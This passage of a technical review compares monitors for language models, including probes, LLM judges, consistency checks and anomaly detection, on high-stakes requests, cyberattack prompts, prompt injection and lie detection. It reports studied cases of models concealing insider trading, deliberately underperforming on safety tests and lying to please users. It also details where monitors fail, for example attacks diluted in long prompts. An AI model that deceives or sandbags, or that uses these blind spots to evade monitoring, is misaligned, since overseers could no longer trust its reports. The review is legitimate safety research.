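Another monitor samples several answers to the same question from the model and measures how well they agree. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) describes the intuition that correct answers tend to be consistent, while invented ones vary and contradict each other. The method resembles an ensemble, except that one model supplies all the answers. Like an ensemble, it misses errors that the answers share, so it would not flag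 a model that gives the same wrong date ten times.

The third kind is a second language model, often called a judge, that reads the conversation. A developer can prompt an existing model or fine-tune one on labelled conversations. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built the prompted version in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They compared the probabilities the judge assigned to two possible continuations, one describing the conversation as high-stakes and the other describing it as low-stakes.

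### Monitors that read the activations

A probe for a language model is usually a small classifier on the activations of one layer. In its simplest form, it averages the activations over all tokens to get a vector x̄ and computes

p = σ(wᵀx̄ + b)

where σ turns any number into a probability. The developer learns w and b from labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost.

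A distance score, such as those that Barkley and colleagues fitted to Qwen3, needs only activations from ordinary prompts and no examples of trouble.

Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same idea to how a model reaches its answers. The developer records the model's internal behavior on trusted cases and flags any case where that behavior is very different, even if the answer looks fine. The record can consist of activations, or of estimates of how much the answer would change if someone altered a particular part of the network. The developer doesn't have to guess what might trigger the odd behavior.

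### Which limits should carry over

The results for image classifiers suggest that each kind of monitor has a weakness. Token probabilities and agreement between answers measure uncertainty about the answer, so they are likely to miss confident errors. A distance score depends on which directions in the activations matter, and ordinary prompts don't show which ones do. A probe is trained on labelled cases and is likely to fail on cases that don't resemble them. These are inferences, and differences between language models and image classifiers could make them wrong.

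Language models are trained on much broader data, and a model that has to continue any text needs features for a very wide range of subjects. Monitoring should therefore be limited less by information missing from the features, and more by information that the features contain but the monitor doesn't use.

Their outputs are also open-ended, which makes uncertainty about facts harder to measure but can make errors easier to find. Suppose a model always answers that the capital of Australia is Canberra but is equally likely to write "Canberra" or "It's Canberra". Each answer then has a probability of only 0.5, even though both state the same fact. But while a second reader can't check the label "dog" on its own, they may find a contradiction in a paragraph of claims or catch a mistake by looking up the facts.

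Internal access also helps more with detecting some things than others. The activations on a prompt are a function of the prompt, so by the data-processing inequality they can't contain more information about it than the text does. A probe's advantage in finding dangerous requests must therefore be that it takes less compute or that the activations are easier to read than the text. But whether a model believes its own answer is a fact about the model, so the activations may contain evidence about it that the conversation lacks.

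### The same prompts for probes and judges

McKenzie and colleagues compared probes and text monitors at finding high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They used GPT-4o to write the training prompts and trained the probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. The six test sets came from other sources, including medical notes, mental-health posts and conversations involving software tools. Five of the six contained natural text rather than text written by a model.

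The probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about the same as judges of 8 to 12 billion parameters, and used roughly a million times less computation. The best judges were larger models. With a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best judge caught 55%. If one conversation in a hundred is high-stakes, then among 10,000 conversations the probe would raise 43 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Neither monitor is good enough to block users automatically, but either could flag conversations for closer review.

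Prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the same network whose activations the probe read, was among the strongest judges, so the network could evidently use evidence in the text that the probe missed. Some of the probe's mistakes seem to come from relying on single words. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it when the researchers removed "emergency". It could also miss requests for "responsible money laundering".

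Adding 32 labelled conversations from the setting where the probe would be used clearly improved the probe, and with more of them it overtook the best prompted judge. McKenzie and colleagues didn't give the fine-tuned judges the same extra examples, so this comparison favors the probe. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test conversations, so all the monitors may partly have learned to reproduce GPT-4o's judgments of high stakes. The researchers labelled a sample by hand, and their labels agreed well with GPT-4o's.

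### Attacks in very long prompts

Google DeepMind faced a harder distribution shift when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained most of their probes only on short prompts and conversations, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. Users can send Gemini prompts of up to about a million tokens, so the long test prompts consisted of a request and a lot of computer code. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

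The table compares three probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompted copy of Flash that read the text. The weighted error in the last row gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack and includes three test sets not shown in the table.

| Error (%) | Flash as judge | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Windowed probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
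| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1 | 11.4 | 10.1 | 6.7 |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6 | 13.7 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 6.1 | 99.1 | 87.9 | 3.0 |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 13.5 | 63.3 | 35.9 | 26.3 |
| Weighted error | 2.04 | 6.18 | 3.53 | 2.64 |

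The averaging probe missed nearly every attack in long prompts because the scores of the other tokens outweighed those of the attack. Suppose each attack token scores +10, every other token scores −1, and a positive average raises an alarm. An attack of 100 tokens in a prompt of 500 gives an average of 1.2, so the probe flags it. The same attack, with the same token scores, gives an average of −0.999 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, so the probe misses it. The attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, also missed most of the attacks when there were so many other tokens.

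Taking the highest score instead of the average has the opposite fault. If a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, and tokens are independent, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. One probe that used maxima over single tokens missed none of the attacks in long prompts but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The windowed probe is a compromise. It computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens,

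s = maxₜ [Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ], with j running from t − 9 to t

where vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ its learned weight. A short attack can then stand out, and a single odd token has less influence.

Image classifiers have no close counterpart to this failure. The activations at the attack tokens held a usable signal, and the designers recovered it by changing how the probe combined its scores, without training on long prompts. However, they had to know in advance that the probe would receive long prompts. The windowed probe still had difficulty detecting attacks spread over a conversation, although its training data included some.

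Flash had the lowest weighted error of all the monitors, but it cost more than 10,000 times as much as a probe. The uncertainty ranges are wide, so the differences among the best monitors may not be real. The work informed probes that Google has deployed in the user-facing version of Gemini.

### Harmless changes and new questions

A useful monitor should also ignore changes that don't matter, such as typos. According to *Latent Undertow* (2026), a study of how typos affect activations, more than 40% of what users send to language models contains typing or grammatical errors. A typo changes the activations sharply at the misspelled token, but the change fades within a handful of tokens. A probe that reads only that position can therefore fail, and reading a few tokens later avoids the problem. This is a covariate shift that can be handled without new labels.

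Changing the language can reduce a probe's performance even less. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-8B to recognize when a tool had returned text containing planted instructions, and made a Chinese copy of the English test environment. Probes trained in one language worked well in the other, as we would expect if broad training gives a model features for meaning that depend little on language.

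Questions from a new source are harder. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on three models, each with fewer than 3 billion parameters, to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Some probes learned from two labels, and others from four balanced classes designed to keep the probe from relying on an answer's form instead of its correctness. On familiar data, the two-label probes did as well or better on two of the three models. On new datasets, the four-class probes did better in five of six comparisons. This suggests that a probe's score on familiar data may partly come from a shortcut that can fail on new data. But the two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

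### Detecting lies

Lie detection is a natural test of whether access to a model's internals helps with monitoring, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) argues that monitoring text alone isn't enough, since a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect the reasoning behind its answer. A model could also learn to write innocent-sounding text.

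Early results were encouraging. In 2025, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* trained a probe on simple examples of honesty and deception, then tested it on more realistic cases in which Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, and at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, it caught 95–99% of deceptive answers.

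Ordinary chat is an easy comparison, much like a far-OOD test set. Apollo Research, the AI safety organization that did the work, reports that the probe also fired when a model honestly confessed to an earlier deception. The probe had apparently learned something about deception as a subject as well as the act. GPT-4o did about as well as the best probes by reading the transcripts, even though the researchers had put more effort into improving the probes.

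Later work found that different types of deception need different probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* improved the AUROC by 0.032 with a single universal probe and by 0.108 when it matched probes to types of deception. The larger gain comes from matching the probes after the fact, so a monitor could achieve it only if the type of deception were known in advance. Li and colleagues' selected image features had the same advantage.

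Detectors that read transcripts rather than activations also depend on familiar cases. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 settings in which models lied, in most cases without being told to. For instance, models changed their answers to please a user or pretended to be bad at chess. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to answer whether the assistant in a transcript had lied. For types of lie in the training data, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. For other types, it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely above the same model prompted without fine-tuning, and training on more types of lie didn't help.

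The much larger Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 with only a prompt. A judge can evidently avoid the problem of unfamiliar lies if it already knows enough to recognize them. However, the labels may inflate such a judge's score, because GPT-5 decided the final labels from the transcripts and additional information about the correct answers, changing about a quarter of the original labels. The data would probably not include lies that only a model's internals could reveal.

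The labels may also be wrong. Researchers often train a model to say something false and count its statements as lies, but the training may have changed what the model believes. A probe that doesn't flag those statements would then be right. Cooney, Africa and Irving argue in *Did you lie?* (2026) that many existing test models have this flaw, which makes both the successes and the failures of earlier detectors hard to interpret. They trained 13 new models and looked in the models' written reasoning for evidence that they believed their statements were false. Detectors based on activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models instructed to lie.

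A few months later, *Telling FIBS* (2026) reported highly effective probes in the same setting. The earlier failure therefore came at least partly from missing signs of the lie that were present in the activations.

### A contest between text and internals

The most direct comparison comes from Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection contest held in July 2026 on models of 27 to 120 billion parameters. In one track, detectors could use the conversation, query the suspect model and use a judge model of 9 billion parameters. In the other, they could also read the suspect model's activations and token probabilities. EleutherAI, a research group that led both tracks for most of the month, published its results on the two validation sets, Iris and Notus. The table averages these results over three model families.

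| AUROC | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organizers' judge, text only | 0.961 | 0.556 |
| Organizers' best probe | 0.746 | 0.543 |
| EleutherAI, text only | 0.966 | 0.885 |
| EleutherAI, with internal access | 0.987 | 0.903 |

In EleutherAI's text method, the judge first answered the question without seeing the suspect's reply. It then rewrote the reply as a numbered list of claims before deciding whether the reply was deceptive. A person can check each claim in the list, whereas a probe gives only a number.

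Internal access raised the overall AUROC from 0.926 to 0.945, which removes about a quarter of the remaining ranking errors. Little of that gain can be credited to probes, because the method used one only when the conversation involved tools and the judge found no claim to check. The method mostly combined the same judge with a measure of how strongly the suspect, after rereading its own conversation, favored "no" over "yes" when asked whether it had been honest.

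EleutherAI had reason to limit the probe's role. When it later ran five of its probes on a wide collection of deception datasets, each had an AUROC significantly below 0.5 on at least one dataset, meaning it tended to rank honest answers there as more deceptive than lies. The contest also favored text-based detection, since most of its lies were false statements about the world that a judge could check. An agent that leaves an awkward result out of a long report may not make any false statement.

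### Anomalies without labelled examples

Mechanistic anomaly detection should avoid the need for labelled lies, because it learns only from trusted behavior. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested it on versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B that they had fine-tuned to answer correctly when a prompt contained one set of names, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained another, such as Bob. They fitted detectors to easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob-like cases among harder questions with new names.

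| Average AUROC | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Distance to nearby activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Effects of altering parts of the network | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Change in the answer after rephrasing | 0.506 | not reported |

Rephrasing the question was the only method here that relied on the answers alone, and it did no better than guessing. A model can follow a faulty rule consistently, so its answers may stay the same when the question is rephrased. The comparison is weak evidence about text monitors in general, because the experiment didn't include a judge that could check the answers.

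The averages hide large differences between tasks. On Llama, detectors averaged above 0.89 on every arithmetic task, but only 0.494 on questions about city populations and 0.528 on judging sentiment, although the model had learned the faulty rule for both. In the population questions, the correct answer was "true" for all the trusted examples and "false" for all the Alice-like test examples. Activations that reflect the answer would therefore look unusual even when nothing was wrong, and a distance score can't distinguish this change from one caused by the model using the faulty rule.

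The detectors also responded to how the model reached its answer, not only to whether the answer was wrong. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where the faulty rule gave the same answer as the correct method, and 0.790 where the answers differed. An alarm on a question where the answers matched is correct if the monitor is meant to find odd reasoning, but false if it is meant to find wrong answers.

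Detection improved when the detector could compare unlabelled examples from the test setting with the trusted data. It then reached 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Like image detectors that learn from deployment inputs, such a detector works only after some anomalies have occurred.

### What labelled errors add in theory

Karbasi and colleagues ask whether an algorithm could ever learn to tell if a language model hallucinates, meaning that it produces false statements. They assume that the set of true statements is one of a known list of candidate sets. The algorithm receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the model would produce any given statement. After each example, it outputs a verdict on whether the model hallucinates, and it succeeds if every verdict after some point is correct.

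A small example shows how this can be impossible. Suppose statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are true or only the first n are, for some unknown n. A model produces every statement, so it hallucinates unless all are true. An adversary shows the detector statements 1, 2, 3 and onward as true examples. At some point the detector has to declare the model free of hallucinations, because all the statements may be true. If that happens after statement 50, the adversary repeats statement 50 until the detector changes its verdict, which it must eventually do because perhaps only the first 50 are true. The adversary then continues with statement 51. By repeating this process, the adversary can make the detector keep changing its verdict forever, even though every statement turns out to be true.

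Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can learn to detect hallucinations from true statements exactly when a learner could identify the whole truth from them. If the truth can be identified, the detector can identify it and compare the model's statements with it. Conversely, if such a detector exists, the learner can use it to test each candidate on a list of possible truths, treating the candidate as if it were a model. The learner discards any candidate that lacks a statement it has seen or in which the detector finds hallucinations, then chooses the first one left. As the learner sees more true statements, its choice eventually settles on the truth.

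Identification requires a condition that Dana Angluin published in 1980. Every possible truth must contain a finite set of statements that no strictly smaller possibility also contains. The set of all statements in the example fails this test, because any finite part of it fits inside the first n for some n. (The illustration in the paper, in which the possible truths are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, actually passes. Any possibility that contains the number 6 contains all multiples of 6, so 6 alone is enough, and detection is possible there.)

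Detection is always possible with labelled errors. The detector eventually receives every statement, labelled true or false, and flags the model as hallucinating once it finds a statement labelled false that the model would produce. Such a statement eventually appears if the model hallucinates, and otherwise the detector never raises an alarm.

This agrees with the results for image detectors, where examples of what to reject also make an otherwise impossible task possible. But the positive theorem applies only to a verdict on the whole model after unlimited time. The labels eventually cover every mistake the model can make, so the detector never has to judge an unfamiliar statement. A deployed monitor has a limited set of labelled errors and must judge new answers one at a time. The drop from 0.95 to about 0.7 that Hopkins and colleagues found comes from having to judge unfamiliar answers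 with limited labels.

### Combining monitors

Probes are cheap to run, so they make a natural first stage. In a cascade, a probe scores every conversation, and the system sends only the uncertain ones to a judge. McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations whose scores were closest to the median and averaged the two monitors' scores. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, a cascade that sent it 40% of conversations worked as well as the judge alone on all of them. Even a judge weaker than the probe improved the results, so the two must have made somewhat different mistakes. With the strongest judge, the cascade saved money but was no more accurate than the judge alone.

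Kramár and colleagues combined the probe with Flash in a cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, and measured a lower error than with either monitor alone. A cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, although here too the uncertainty ranges overlap. A cascade can't correct the probe's confident misses, because it doesn't send those prompts to Flash. With the averaging probe, those misses could include most attacks in long prompts.

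How much a second monitor helps depends on whether the errors coincide. Suppose both monitors read everything and an alarm from either is enough. If they miss shares a and b of the bad cases, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

ab + ρ √(a(1 − a) b(1 − b))

If two monitors each miss 10% of the cases they should catch, the share that both miss is 1% if their misses are independent, 5.5% if the correlation between their misses is 0.5, and 10% if they always miss the same cases. Flagging a case whenever either monitor flags it can nearly double the false alarms.

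Two monitors of the same activations are likely to be near the bad end of that range. Johnston and colleagues found that different activation-based detectors succeeded and failed on the same tasks and layers, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between their AUROCs. The correlation with a detector based on altering the network was only 0.60, but a simple combination of the two kinds brought no improvement. These correlations describe whole tasks rather than individual cases, so they don't give ρ directly.

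A probe and a judge differ more, but a probe that works well alone may still add little to a judge. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim) therefore proposes measuring a probe by how much it improves monitoring over a capable judge that reads only text. *Telling FIBS* reports that direct comparisons of the two have had mixed results, and that in one case internal methods gave no benefit to an AI agent auditing other models.

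Judges can also share errors with the model they are judging. EleutherAI collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it had always got wrong. It paired every question with the same reply, in which the model said it didn't know. The reply was a lie for the first 60 questions and honest for the rest. Three judges still separated the lies from the honest replies with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Whether a judge could answer the question was a better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82. When one model didn't know an answer, the other didn't know it either about 96% of the time, compared with an overall rate of about 23%.

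This overlap helps a judge catch a model that pretends to be ignorant, but it should make honest mistakes harder to catch. If a model gives the wrong dose for a rare drug because the correct one was missing from its training data, the judge may well have learned from similar data and accept the answer. A probe for lies has nothing to detect because the model isn't lying. A probe for factual correctness can use only the information in the model's activations, so someone has to look up the dose to catch the error.
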